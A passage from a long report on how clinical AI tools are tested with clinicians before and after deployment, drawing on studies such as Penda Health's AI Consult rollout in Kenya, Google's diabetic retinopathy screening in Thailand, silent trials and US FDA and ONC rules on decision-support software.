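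Being watched probably makes clinicians more careful. Richardson and colleagues warn that it may have changed how their three clinicians behaved. The radiologists in the Evans study missed fewer cancers when they knew they were in a study, but cancers were also far more common in that session, so either or both could explain the difference.

Moving the test to the workplace doesn't seem to matter much by itself. *Radiologist Self-training* compares 325 readings of mammogram test sets at workshops with 237 that radiologists did at their own clinics, and finds no significant overall difference in performance. The radiologists in both places knew they were taking a test. So a mock ward inside a real hospital may be no more realistic than one in a university if the doctors know that someone has planted the errors.

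Clinicians pay more attention to a new tool than to an old one. In a think-aloud session, they are usually seeing the tool for the first time, and someone is waiting to hear their opinion of it. In Wisconsin and Utah, completion of the calculator started low and kept falling over nearly three years. Staff turnover adds to the problem. A nurse told Tiase and colleagues that many coworkers who had joined after the launch didn't know the tool existed.

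A test with one clinician leaves out how colleagues can help or hinder. In the mock ward, a scripted nurse persuaded two of 38 doctors to accept a dose that they had wanted to stop. Staffing and room arrangements may matter more than persuasion. The nurse-led version of the antibiotic tool needed one nurse to assess the patient by phone and usually another to see them in the clinic. Some of the phone nurses worked from home and couldn't tell how busy the clinic was. At one clinic with three nurses, one left, another went on maternity leave, and the remaining staff struggled to cover the work. Nurses elsewhere had no room of their own and had to find a free one when the patient arrived. Clinics that kept a room for nurse visits found the tool easier to adopt.

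## What observation of deployed AI found that earlier tests had missed

Google's eye screening system had better evidence of accuracy when it reached Thai clinics than most medical AI has at that stage. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A nurse photographs the eye, and the system grades the photo and recommends whether to refer the patient to a specialist. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) had compared the system with human graders on 25,326 photos from Thailand's national screening programme. All of those photos were clear enough to grade, so the study did not test how the system would handle unclear ones.

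For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Few clinics had a room that the nurses could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and many photos were poor. In the first six months the system rejected about a fifth of 1,838 photos, including some that nurses thought they could read. Where the internet connection was slow, a photo took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, so patients had to wait.

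Rejecting a poor photo is safer than guessing, but it sends more people to specialists, because the screening programme also referred patients whose photos the system couldn't grade. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients need a specialist, and that the system is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy eyes. If it can grade every photo, 180 people are referred. If it can't grade the photos of 210 patients, the programme refers about 142 of the remaining 790 plus all 210, or about 352 in total. Referrals nearly double, even though accuracy on gradable photos is still 90%.

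The system remained accurate in the clinics. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which followed 7,651 patients between 2018 and 2020, it was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Nearly a third of the patients were referred for disease, ungradable photos or poor eyesight.

Most nurses felt able to spot the disease but not to judge its severity, so an instant grade should have helped them. But some discouraged patients from joining the study, because a referral could mean a long and possibly unnecessary trip to a distant hospital. Accuracy tests don't cover these decisions, and a log of accepted and rejected recommendations would not show them either, because those patients never got a recommendation.

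Researchers could have discovered the photo rejections with a small test before deployment. If a fifth of photos fail, a nurse who takes 20 in an ordinary clinic room has a 99% chance of seeing at least one rejection. The reluctance to refer patients would have been much harder to discover in advance, because it depended on how far they lived from the hospital.

### A button for advice in Kenyan clinics

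Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe without a doctor after three years of training and a supervised year. In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult to its medical record system. In the first version, clinicians clicked a button to have a language model comment on the notes, diagnosis and treatment.

Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that, before launch, Penda's technology team ran representative cases in a copy of the system with no real patients and deliberately tried to provoke bad advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases soon after launch. The team found no unsafe advice in 99 of them, and the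 other had too little documentation to judge.

A larger review found quite a lot. For Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians whom Penda recruited for the purpose examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), of which 37 raised major concerns. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of 99 clean cases in a row was

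0.922⁹⁹ ≈ 0.03%,

so bad luck can't explain the difference. The audit probably applied a more lenient standard, or the advice differed between the two periods. For major concerns alone, the chance of 99 clean cases is about 8%, so the audit was also too small to be reassuring about those.

Some mistakes arose from how Kenyan clinicians write notes and where they work. The model interpreted "FGC", meaning fair general condition, as female genital circumcision. It flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although saturation is normally lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Clinicians told interviewers that the model mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic and recommended drugs they couldn't get in Kenya. Developers are unlikely to include such details in test cases unless they already know about them.

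The most alarming result, reported by Agweyu and colleagues, is that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones, although the two percentages measure different things. The 58% is the share of harmful recommendations that reviewers found, fully or partly, in the final notes. The 22% seems to be the share of visits with a safety problem in the original notes in which the advice led the clinician to reduce the problem (118 of 547).

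A clinician who changed nothing could therefore raise the first figure and lower the second. A later audit of the major cases found that many were judgement calls and that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. If the clinician then left the notes unchanged, the case may have counted as harmful advice that the clinician followed. Clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of visits, so this could explain much of the gap. The review still found 67 visits in which potentially harmful advice matched the final notes, and clinicians' ratings did not reflect this problem. They rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive.

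### Alerts that open by themselves

Penda's first version needed a click, but the second, from January 2025, automatically checks the notes whenever the clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication list. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell is optional to open, and a red alert blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. The clinician can then change the plan or leave it.

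Penda's staff tested this version much more thoroughly before launch, and Korom and colleagues describe which problems they found at each stage.

| Problem | When the team found it | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice arrived after the clinician had sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory | Before launch | The check runs as soon as the clinician leaves a field |
| Acknowledging a red alert started another check, which produced more alerts | Before launch | Acknowledging an alert no longer starts a check |
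| Clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming | Before launch | A green tick appears when there is no concern |
| Too many red alerts asked for a more complete history | Before launch | A more lenient threshold |
| The AI asked for tests that the clinics didn't have | During rollout, from surveys and group discussions | New instructions to the model |
| Responses slowed down when many clinicians used the tool at once | During rollout, by shadowing clinicians at every clinic | Faster code, with an average response under three seconds |
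| Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines | During rollout | Coaching to write notes during the visit |

Testing before launch caught faults in the design of the alerts but missed those that depended on how many people used the tool and how they already worked.

The rollout was also an experiment in which Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, it ran in "shadow mode", checking the notes and storing its responses without showing them. In both groups, Penda could then count the visits "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category was still red.

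At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts behaved almost like those who didn't, even though Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally good. From March, managers showed each clinician their own rate and how it ranked among their colleagues', and respected colleagues at each clinic coached them weekly. The rate then fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed around 40% among the others.

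A lower rate means that clinicians complied with the alerts more often, which is good only when the alerts are right. Independent physicians rated a random sample of the visits and found treatment errors in 68% of those in which the treatment check ended red, 54% of those that ended yellow and 34% of those that ended green. The colours were informative, but the raters saw no treatment error in about a third of the visits left in red, and a clinician who wanted a good ranking had a reason to comply with those alerts too.

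### Fewer errors in the notes, similar results for patients

The same physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. During the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and helped analyse it.

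The raters saw only what clinicians had written, and two physicians rating the same visit agreed only somewhat more often than chance on whether it contained an error. The tool also led clinicians to write longer notes, which by the end had about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better notes rather than better care, though the raters also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions, which longer notes alone wouldn't produce. Patients who answered a follow-up call were about equally likely to say they weren't feeling better, 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it.

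*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in the same clinics that tested the effect on patients more directly. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others.

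Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. If they approved of all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, they approved of only 89 of the other 805. With this tool, under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance, mainly because wrong alerts were rare.

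### Reliance over months

Logs can record behaviour over a much longer period than a test session. Penda's logs cover eight months of the first version and eleven weeks of the second.

| What Penda recorded | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in which clinicians asked the first version for advice | 4% | 47% |
| Visits left in red, clinicians who saw the alerts | 35–40% | 20% |
| Visits left in red, alerts hidden | 35–40% | 40% |
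| Visits in which the first check was red, clinicians who saw the alerts | 45% | 35% |
| Visits in which the first check was red, alerts hidden | 45–50% | 45–50% |
| Negative ratings of the second version, among responses that clinicians rated | 13% | 4–7% |

Use of the first version of the tool rose a great deal as clinicians got training and saw colleagues use it, whereas use of the rule-based antibiotic calculator declined steadily over nearly three years. Clinicians increasingly chose the tool's short summary over its long answer. Some kept the long answer for complicated cases, which is sensible unless a clinician is wrong about which cases are simple.

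The average for the second version also obscures differences between clinicians. The most responsive tenth left at most 20% of visits in red at the start and none by the end. The least responsive tenth got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had disengaged from the tool. A test with a handful of volunteers is unlikely to include those clinicians.

The falling share of visits that began in red could mean that clinicians learned from the alerts and made fewer mistakes before seeing one, or that they learned to word their notes in ways that triggered fewer alerts. Both are probably true to some extent. Penda didn't take the tool away from any clinicians to see whether the improvement lasted without it.

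There is some evidence that using AI makes doctors worse at working without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed too, but the drop is large enough to justify a randomised trial.

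These findings don't show whether clinicians' reliance on the AI stabilizes over time. The Kenyan trial, unlike the earlier rollout, offered no incentives for following the alerts, and it reported only one overall adherence rate, so it can't show whether clinicians returned to their earlier habits once managers stopped comparing them. The logs also don't distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice over time.

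### What a silent trial can catch

In a silent trial, the model runs on live patient data with its output hidden, and the team compares each prediction with what later happened to the patient. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, ran one for a model that reads ultrasound images of babies with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The model predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery.

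A model for detecting kidney obstruction in babies had an AUROC of 0.90 on held-back images from its original dataset. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than an unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on images from current clinic visits while doctors treated the babies as usual. On these images, its AUROC was 0.50 because it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

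The team first suspected that the model performed poorly because the new patients were younger and had the problem on a different side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files, and the new ones were PNG files that looked normal to a person. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. After the team retrained the model with the new data, the AUROC was about 0.91 in a second silent trial with 711 kidneys.

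A usability session with stored images would have missed this, since those images were in the right format. Silent running can also reveal a badly chosen dataset. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for connecting models to hospital records, gives the example of developers who exclude patients for reasons that become known only after the model has to make its prediction. The model is then used on ward patients of a kind that was missing from its development data.

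Hiding the output also keeps the comparison fair. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. If the surgeons had seen the scores, a high score might have persuaded them to operate, and the operation would then have counted as evidence that the model was right. This problem is hard to avoid once a tool is in use, so the silent trial may be the last chance to measure accuracy without it. Many teams don't use that chance well. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that far fewer studies checked the output against the patients' actual condition than reported technical scores.

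A silent trial can't measure how much clinicians rely on the AI. Kwong's team timed untrained users, who got a prediction in under a minute, but this shows only that the software is quick to operate. Penda's shadow mode provided information about clinicians only because another group saw the alerts at the same time.

### Small live studies and the DECIDE-AI guideline

After the silent stage, a few clinicians can start to use the tool on real patients under close supervision. In the Thai screening study, regional eye specialists checked every photo, which protected patients and gave the researchers a second opinion on each of the system's grades. But the checks may have made nurses less careful if they knew that someone else would look.

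DECIDE-AI, the 2022 guideline by Vasey and colleagues, sets out what to report from such early live studies. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. On human factors, it asks authors to:

- name the methods they used, the situations they covered and the people who took part, including any training
- report how much people used the tool and whether they used it as intended
- report how often users agreed with it, why they departed from it, and when it changed their minds
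- give the usability results and show how performance changed as users gained experience
- list significant errors, including users' own, and every change to the tool during the study, with reasons

Penda's rollout was larger than the studies the guideline was written for, but the guideline's list is still a useful check on it. Korom and colleagues describe the changes to the tool in unusual detail, and their logs show how clinicians' behaviour changed with experience. Their reporting is weakest on why clinicians departed from the advice. They acknowledge that a visit left in red could mean that the clinician didn't see the alert, didn't read it, or read it and disagreed. Each of these needs a different remedy. A box for entering a reason might have distinguished them, but it would have added another interruption.

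DECIDE-AI covers reporting and doesn't set a minimum sample or an acceptable rate of over-reliance, so a study can meet every item and still be too small to measure reliance on wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review of models that help choose heart rhythm drugs, therefore treats the early live stage as one step between a silent study and a randomised trial, with monitoring of the tool in use after the trial.

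### Whether rollout can replace testing

Penda's experience gives some support to the argument for rolling out first. The team found the slow responses, the late notes and the clinicians' indifference to good alerts in working clinics, and dealt with them within weeks. Random assignment gave a fairer comparison than most simulations do. Delay also does some harm when usual care is poor. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the raters saw treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, so a tool that prevents even a few of them helps patients every day it is in use.

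Testing before launch could have caught some of the problems found during the rollout. For example, engineers can send thousands of artificial requests to a server to see whether it slows down. Red alerts also didn't appear reliably on clinicians' screens early in the rollout. During that period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the AI had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them. A young adult with chest pain died in the comparison group, where the tool had also raised red alerts, but nobody could see them because it was in shadow mode. The tool caused neither death, but the first case shows why teams should check that alerts appear before patients depend on them.

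The larger difficulty is detecting rare errors. In the trial, the investigators attributed no serious harm to the AI among about 4,700 patients, which puts the 95% upper bound on the true rate at about one in 1,600. Penda has 400,000 visits a year, so the result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 250 serious harms from the AI each year. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

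When wrong advice is rare, it is also hard to study whether clinicians rely on it. The experts in the trial judged 1.1% of red alerts clearly unsafe. At that rate, they would have to review about 6,900 alerts to find 76 unsafe recommendations, the number that 38 doctors faced in total in the Imperial mock ward. Routine incident reports are no substitute for this review, since Penda's staff filed only 12 during the rollout, across nearly 40,000 visits.

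A poor launch can also damage trust, and fixing the advice doesn't immediately restore it. Clinicians at Penda lost confidence in the first version when its advice didn't fit local practice, and Agweyu and colleagues think this is one reason the clinicians later ignored good advice.

How much testing a tool needs before rollout depends on what happens when it goes wrong. AI Consult comments on a plan the clinician has already made, and a clinician who ignores it gives the care the patient would have had anyway. A short usability test, a load test and a silent stage may be enough for such a tool before a cautious randomised rollout. With a sepsis display, a wrong dose can harm a patient before any weekly review of the logs, so it seems hard to justify waiting until rollout to learn whether doctors stop a bad dose.

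Staged rollout works as a test only if the organisation is prepared to change or withdraw the tool. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in routine care.

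## How often the tests are done and why they are skipped

No public register records whether clinicians tested an AI tool's interface before it went live. The FDA publishes a list of authorised AI devices, with summaries for most of them. Researchers have reviewed these summaries several times, but they mostly recorded trials, sample sizes and accuracy figures. Nobody seems to have counted usability tests, so any estimate of how common they are must rest on indirect evidence.

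### What researchers have counted

The largest count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covers every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Its count of three tested devices is probably a little low, because the researchers used automated searches to find published studies and looked for trial registrations only through links in the FDA's summaries. Even if they missed most of the studies, the share of devices tested would still be tiny.

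*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looks at what companies disclosed about 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023. The table combines its figures with a count of the devices authorised in 2024.

| What the public record shows | Devices |
|---|---|
| Some details of a study, cleared 1995–2023 | 368 of 691 (53%) |
| The sample size, cleared 1995–2023 | 323 of 691 (47%) |
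| A randomised trial, cleared 1995–2023 | 6 of 691 (1%) |
| Both sensitivity and specificity, authorised in 2024 | 49 of 168 (29%) |

These figures show how little the summaries contain, so a summary that doesn't mention a usability test isn't proof that no test took place. Companies must have measured the accuracy of more than 29% of these devices in some way. Of 1,016 AI devices authorised by December 2024, about 16% had a summary with no AI-specific detail. A company may also have run a full human factors validation test and kept the report in its own files, because its submission fell into a category that doesn't require the report. Companies almost never publish their formative tests.

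A summary's statement that human factors testing was successful doesn't show whether participants ever saw wrong advice. For a sepsis display, whether they did matters more than whether the company ran a test.

Recalls don't settle the matter either. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 devices, 60 of which were involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors. MedTech Dive reports that about 40% of the recalled devices from private companies had no clinical validation, compared with 78% from larger public companies and 97% from smaller public companies. But clinical validation in that study isn't usability testing, and a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation is unlikely to trigger a recall.

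Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models, most often from the company that supplied their record software. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins and those that built their own models were more likely to run these checks. The survey figures don't measure whether nurses or doctors tried the models' alerts before deployment, but a hospital that hasn't checked accuracy seems unlikely to have run a simulation.

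The best historical count concerns electronic health records, because US certification rules made vendors publish their usability reports. In 2015 Raj Ratwani and colleagues examined the reports of 41 vendors. About a third had not stated a user-centred design process, as the rules required. Health Data Management's *EHR Vendors Not Meeting ONC Usability Testing Standards* gives the other main findings:

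- 63% of vendors tested fewer than the recommended 15 users
- 17% tested a system meant for physicians without any physicians
- 12% gave too little detail to tell whether physicians took part

This evidence is old and concerns record software, not AI. It still matters because these vendors often tested badly even though they had a legal duty to test and knew that outsiders could read the results. AI vendors with no such duty may well do worse, though newer companies may care more about design than record vendors did a decade ago.

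### Decision support that US law leaves out of device regulation

Some tools escape the FDA's human factors expectations because the law doesn't count them as devices. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the main US device law. Software for clinicians is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
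2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software to decide about an individual patient.

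Software for patients or their carers doesn't qualify, and the FDA's ordinary digital health policies still apply to it.

The wording is very open to interpretation, mostly in the third and fourth criteria. The FDA read those two narrowly in September 2022 and more loosely in its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*.

| Issue | 2022 reading | 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A main reason for reading the third criterion narrowly | The third criterion no longer rests on it |
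| Time-critical decisions | Software that supports them fails the third criterion | The problem falls under the fourth criterion, since a hurried clinician can't review the basis |
| A single recommendation | Fails the third criterion, which calls for a list of options | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |

The change on single recommendations is a decision not to enforce, so the software legally remains a device and the FDA could reverse its policy. The change is sensible in one respect, because the 2022 reading gave a company with one good answer a reason to add weaker ones so that the screen showed a list. A list does not guarantee protection against automation bias, since the radiologists in the earlier experiment followed wrong advice more readily when it came as a ranked list.

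The FDA still recommends that companies help clinicians review the basis of the software's advice. The software or its labelling should state the intended use, the intended users and patients, and the information the software needs. It should also explain in plain language how the algorithm works, how the developers validated it and what data they used. The clinician should be able to see what is unusual or missing in the patient's data.

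The tools from earlier sections show where the line probably falls for products sold in the United States.

| Tool | Criterion that matters most | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Strep throat calculator based on four findings | Meets all four, since a clinician can redo the sum | Not a device |
| AI skin microscope for melanoma | Fails the first, because it analyses an image | Device |
| Sepsis display with hourly doses | Fails the fourth, because the model is opaque and the decision urgent | Device |
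| Language model that comments on a clinician's notes | Fourth, because its written reasons may not be its real basis | Open to argument |

The new policy on single recommendations does not help the sepsis display either, because a company would struggle to show that the recommended dose was the only appropriate option.

The exemption depends only on whether a clinician can check a tool's advice, so a tool can qualify even if hardly anyone uses it. The strep calculator qualifies easily because its logic is so simple, and nobody would call it dangerous, but few clinicians used it when it moved to new clinics.

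The fourth criterion also assumes that a clinician who can see the reasons for a conclusion will not rely too heavily on it, and companies don't have to test this. Most of the experiments on explanations described earlier give that assumption little support. A usability test could show whether clinicians can actually review the basis for a conclusion on a given screen. But a company can decide that its product is exempt without running one, because it makes that judgement itself and doesn't have to ask the FDA.

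The exemption has a reasonable defence. Doctors have always used textbooks, scoring systems and guidelines that no device regulator approved, and software that reproduces a published score adds little risk beyond that of the paper version. Requiring a validation test for every such calculator would probably mean fewer calculators. The defence weakens as the basis for the software's output becomes harder to inspect, so the dispute is mostly about language models and opaque risk scores.

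A tool may also reach wards without FDA review even when it is doubtful that it qualifies for the exemption. The 2022 guidance gave software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts clinicians as an example of a device. By then, the record company Epic had supplied a sepsis prediction model to hundreds of US hospitals without FDA clearance. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. If hospitals relied on the model without first checking its accuracy, they probably didn't test its usability either.

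The European Union has no equivalent exemption. Its device rules cover software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions and usually require an outside body to assess it. A European strep calculator could therefore face usability requirements that an American one does not.

### The usability rule for health record software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a separate certification programme for health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so the large vendors seek it.

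One of the criteria, safety-enhanced design, requires the vendor to apply a user-centred design process to certain functions, test them with users and publish a report. According to Healthcare Dive, the functions in the version that Ratwani and colleagues studied were mostly about medicines: electronic ordering, two kinds of drug interaction check, medication and allergy lists, administration records, electronic prescribing, and reconciling a patient's information from different sources. ONC later set a minimum of ten test participants and extended the criterion to the software's decision support function.

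That extension covers AI tools only indirectly. The vendor tests the general software that displays decision support in the record, usually with its own sample content. It doesn't have to test each model that a hospital later adds, so a vendor could fully meet the requirement while a particular sepsis alert went live untested.

In December 2025 ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, including safety-enhanced design (*HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*). According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC's reasons for dropping safety-enhanced design were that vendors had widely adopted the underlying practices, few people used the published reports, and the administrative cost was no longer justified.

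The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a few readers may be enough if one of them checks the reports. Ratwani and colleagues used the published reports to show that many vendors weren't testing properly, which is what such reports are for. The first reason may well be true by now, but someone would have to repeat the 2015 count to establish it.

The final rule, issued on 26 October 2026, cut 14 criteria instead of 34. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC kept the baseline usability requirements. According to Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, safety-enhanced design remains a requirement, but vendors will attest that they meet it instead of submitting summative test results. The two accounts can both be true, since ONC can keep a requirement and ask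 for less proof of it. Without test reports, nobody outside the company could repeat Ratwani's study.

The old requirement has not yet expired. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and some parts on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Congress's audit office.

The rule also ends a separate AI labeling requirement. Since January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool has had to give users access to a label with 31 facts about the tool, including who built and funded it, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, and how well it performs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the label, its removal, and the duty to manage the tool's risks. The label covered the model and its upkeep, not whether clinicians had tried the screen, so hospitals lose no usability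 evidence when it is removed, but they do lose an easy way to find out how a vendor validated a model.

According to Gayed, ONC concluded that clinicians in high-pressure work made little use of the labels. That is believable, and it is a human factors finding. A doctor at a bedside has no time to read 31 facts about a model, but a committee deciding whether to turn it on might want all of them. A few test sessions with each group could have shown who needed the label and where to put it.

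### What gets in the way of testing

Clinicians' time is probably the hardest obstacle, more because of scheduling than cost. By the earlier estimate, comparing a calm mock ward with a rushed one would take about 163 doctors for an hour each, and few intensive care units employ that many. At an assumed $200 an hour, their time would cost about $33,000, a modest sum for a company but a difficult one for a hospital department. Either would still have to schedule those hours around the care of very sick patients.

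The cost of a simulation suite is hard to estimate from published studies. Benjamin Zendejas and colleagues reviewed 967 comparative studies of simulation in medical education in 2013 and found that only 59 (6%) reported any costs. Managers can easily refuse to fund a mock ward when they don't know what it will cost. Hospitals that already have a suite for training could run the tests there for much less, though the tests would compete with training sessions for rooms and staff.

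ONC expects the whole October rule to save record vendors $108.1 million a year. It also gives this as $1.55 billion, which is the same annual saving continued forever and discounted at 7% a year (108.1 / 0.07 ≈ 1,544). Testing under the safety-enhanced design criterion is only one of the costs the rule cuts, and the saving is spread over all certified developers, so the estimate gives no reason to think that usability tests were ruinously expensive.

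Frequent updates make test results go out of date. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes to an AI device in advance, which lets the company make those changes without a new submission each time. If a team needs three months to prepare, run and analyse a validation test and the model changes every three months, the results always describe the previous version. This is a reason not to repeat the full test for every update, but a poor reason to skip the first one, because some findings, such as how doctors respond to a plainly wrong dose, still apply after the model changes.

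Local configuration is a more serious difficulty, because a vendor's test can't cover every arrangement its customers will choose, and most customers never test their own. Each hospital using Epic's sepsis model could choose the score at which an alert appeared. Raising that threshold cuts false alarms but misses more patients, so nurses at two hospitals with the same software can have quite different experiences of it. Hospitals also decide who receives the alert and what else appears beside it. The antibiotic calculator went through tests at its new clinics but still became easy to overlook after the team changed how it appeared.

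This leads to a gap in responsibility. The vendor doesn't know the ward, and the hospital may be unable to see how the model works, so each can plausibly expect the other to test the two together. In the dispute over the October rule, for example, health providers objected to dropping the privacy and security criteria because, Gayed reports, they would have to verify those features themselves, and small and rural hospitals have the least power to demand them in a contract. The American Hospital Association (2026) also asked ONC to keep those criteria, and ONC did. The same reasoning applies to usability evidence. A large university hospital can ask a vendor for test results or run its own sessions, while a rural one will probably accept whatever the vendor provides.

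Finally, many teams believe they have already done the testing. Human factors engineers use "validation" for a test with users, but in machine learning it means checking a model on data held back from its training. When a developer tells a hospital committee that a model is "validated", the two sides can sincerely understand the word differently. The hospital survey and most silent trials add to the confusion because they focus on the model. A committee that sees an AUROC of 0.90 may not think to ask how nurses responded to the alert.

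### The case for going live without a test

The best argument for skipping a test is that delay also harms patients. ONC makes a related argument in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the October rule. It says that with fewer requirements, developers will have more time for what hospitals need, and more competition will give hospitals more choice.

A simple model shows when this argument works. Suppose the tool prevents *b* harms a week and the test delays launch by *d* weeks. Let *q* be the chance that the test reveals a harmful fault, *h* the number of harms a week that the fault would cause, and *t* the number of weeks before staff would notice and fix it in ordinary use. Testing first prevents more harm than it causes if

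*q* × *h* × *t* > *b* × *d*.

Suppose a tool would prevent one harm a week, and testing has a 20% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause two harms a week for the ten weeks staff would take to notice it. Testing would then prevent 0.2 × 2 × 10 = 4 harms on average. A simulation study that delays the launch by twelve weeks would do more harm than good, because the tool would have prevented 12 harms in that time. A two-week round of short sessions would be worth doing, because the delay would allow only two. If staff would need a year to notice the fault, testing would prevent about 21 harms on average, and even the twelve-week study would be worth doing.

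The numbers are invented, but the inequality helps show where people disagree. Those who want to launch first usually assume a large *b* and a small *t*, and both assumptions can be challenged. Nobody knows *b* before the tool is in use, and it can even be negative, as it was for the kidney injury alert that worsened outcomes. The size of *t* depends on the fault. Slow responses or a missing button show up within days, but a habit of accepting bad doses may never show up in the logs. Learning in use is therefore a good way to find faults that annoy clinicians, but it is likely to miss those they don't notice.

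The delay *d* can also be close to zero. A hospital can hold its usability sessions while it runs the model silently for a few months before launch, or during the weeks it spends on contracts and installation. The trade-off arises only if the team doesn't start thinking about testing until the tool is ready to switch on.

The other common justification for skipping the tests is that the tool is low risk, and for some tools this is fair. If following a wrong suggestion does little damage, testing in a mock ward would be a waste of money. But the teams judging the risk often look only at the recommendation itself. A reminder to order a harmless blood test looks safe, but if it fires fifty times a day, nurses may start to dismiss the serious alerts that appear in the same place. A low-risk tool also takes up time and attention even when it does nothing useful.

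### Cheaper tests and their limits

Remote sessions cost the least because clinicians can join from an office or from home. A hospital could run a shorter version of the video-call study of the sepsis model. Each clinician would work silently through a few cases on the real screen, including one with a dangerous recommendation.

| Clinicians, 20 minutes each | Clinician time | If every one rejects the wrong advice, the true acceptance rate is probably below |
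|---|---|---|
| 5 | under 2 hours | 45% |
| 15 | 5 hours | 18% |
| 59 | about 20 hours | 5% |

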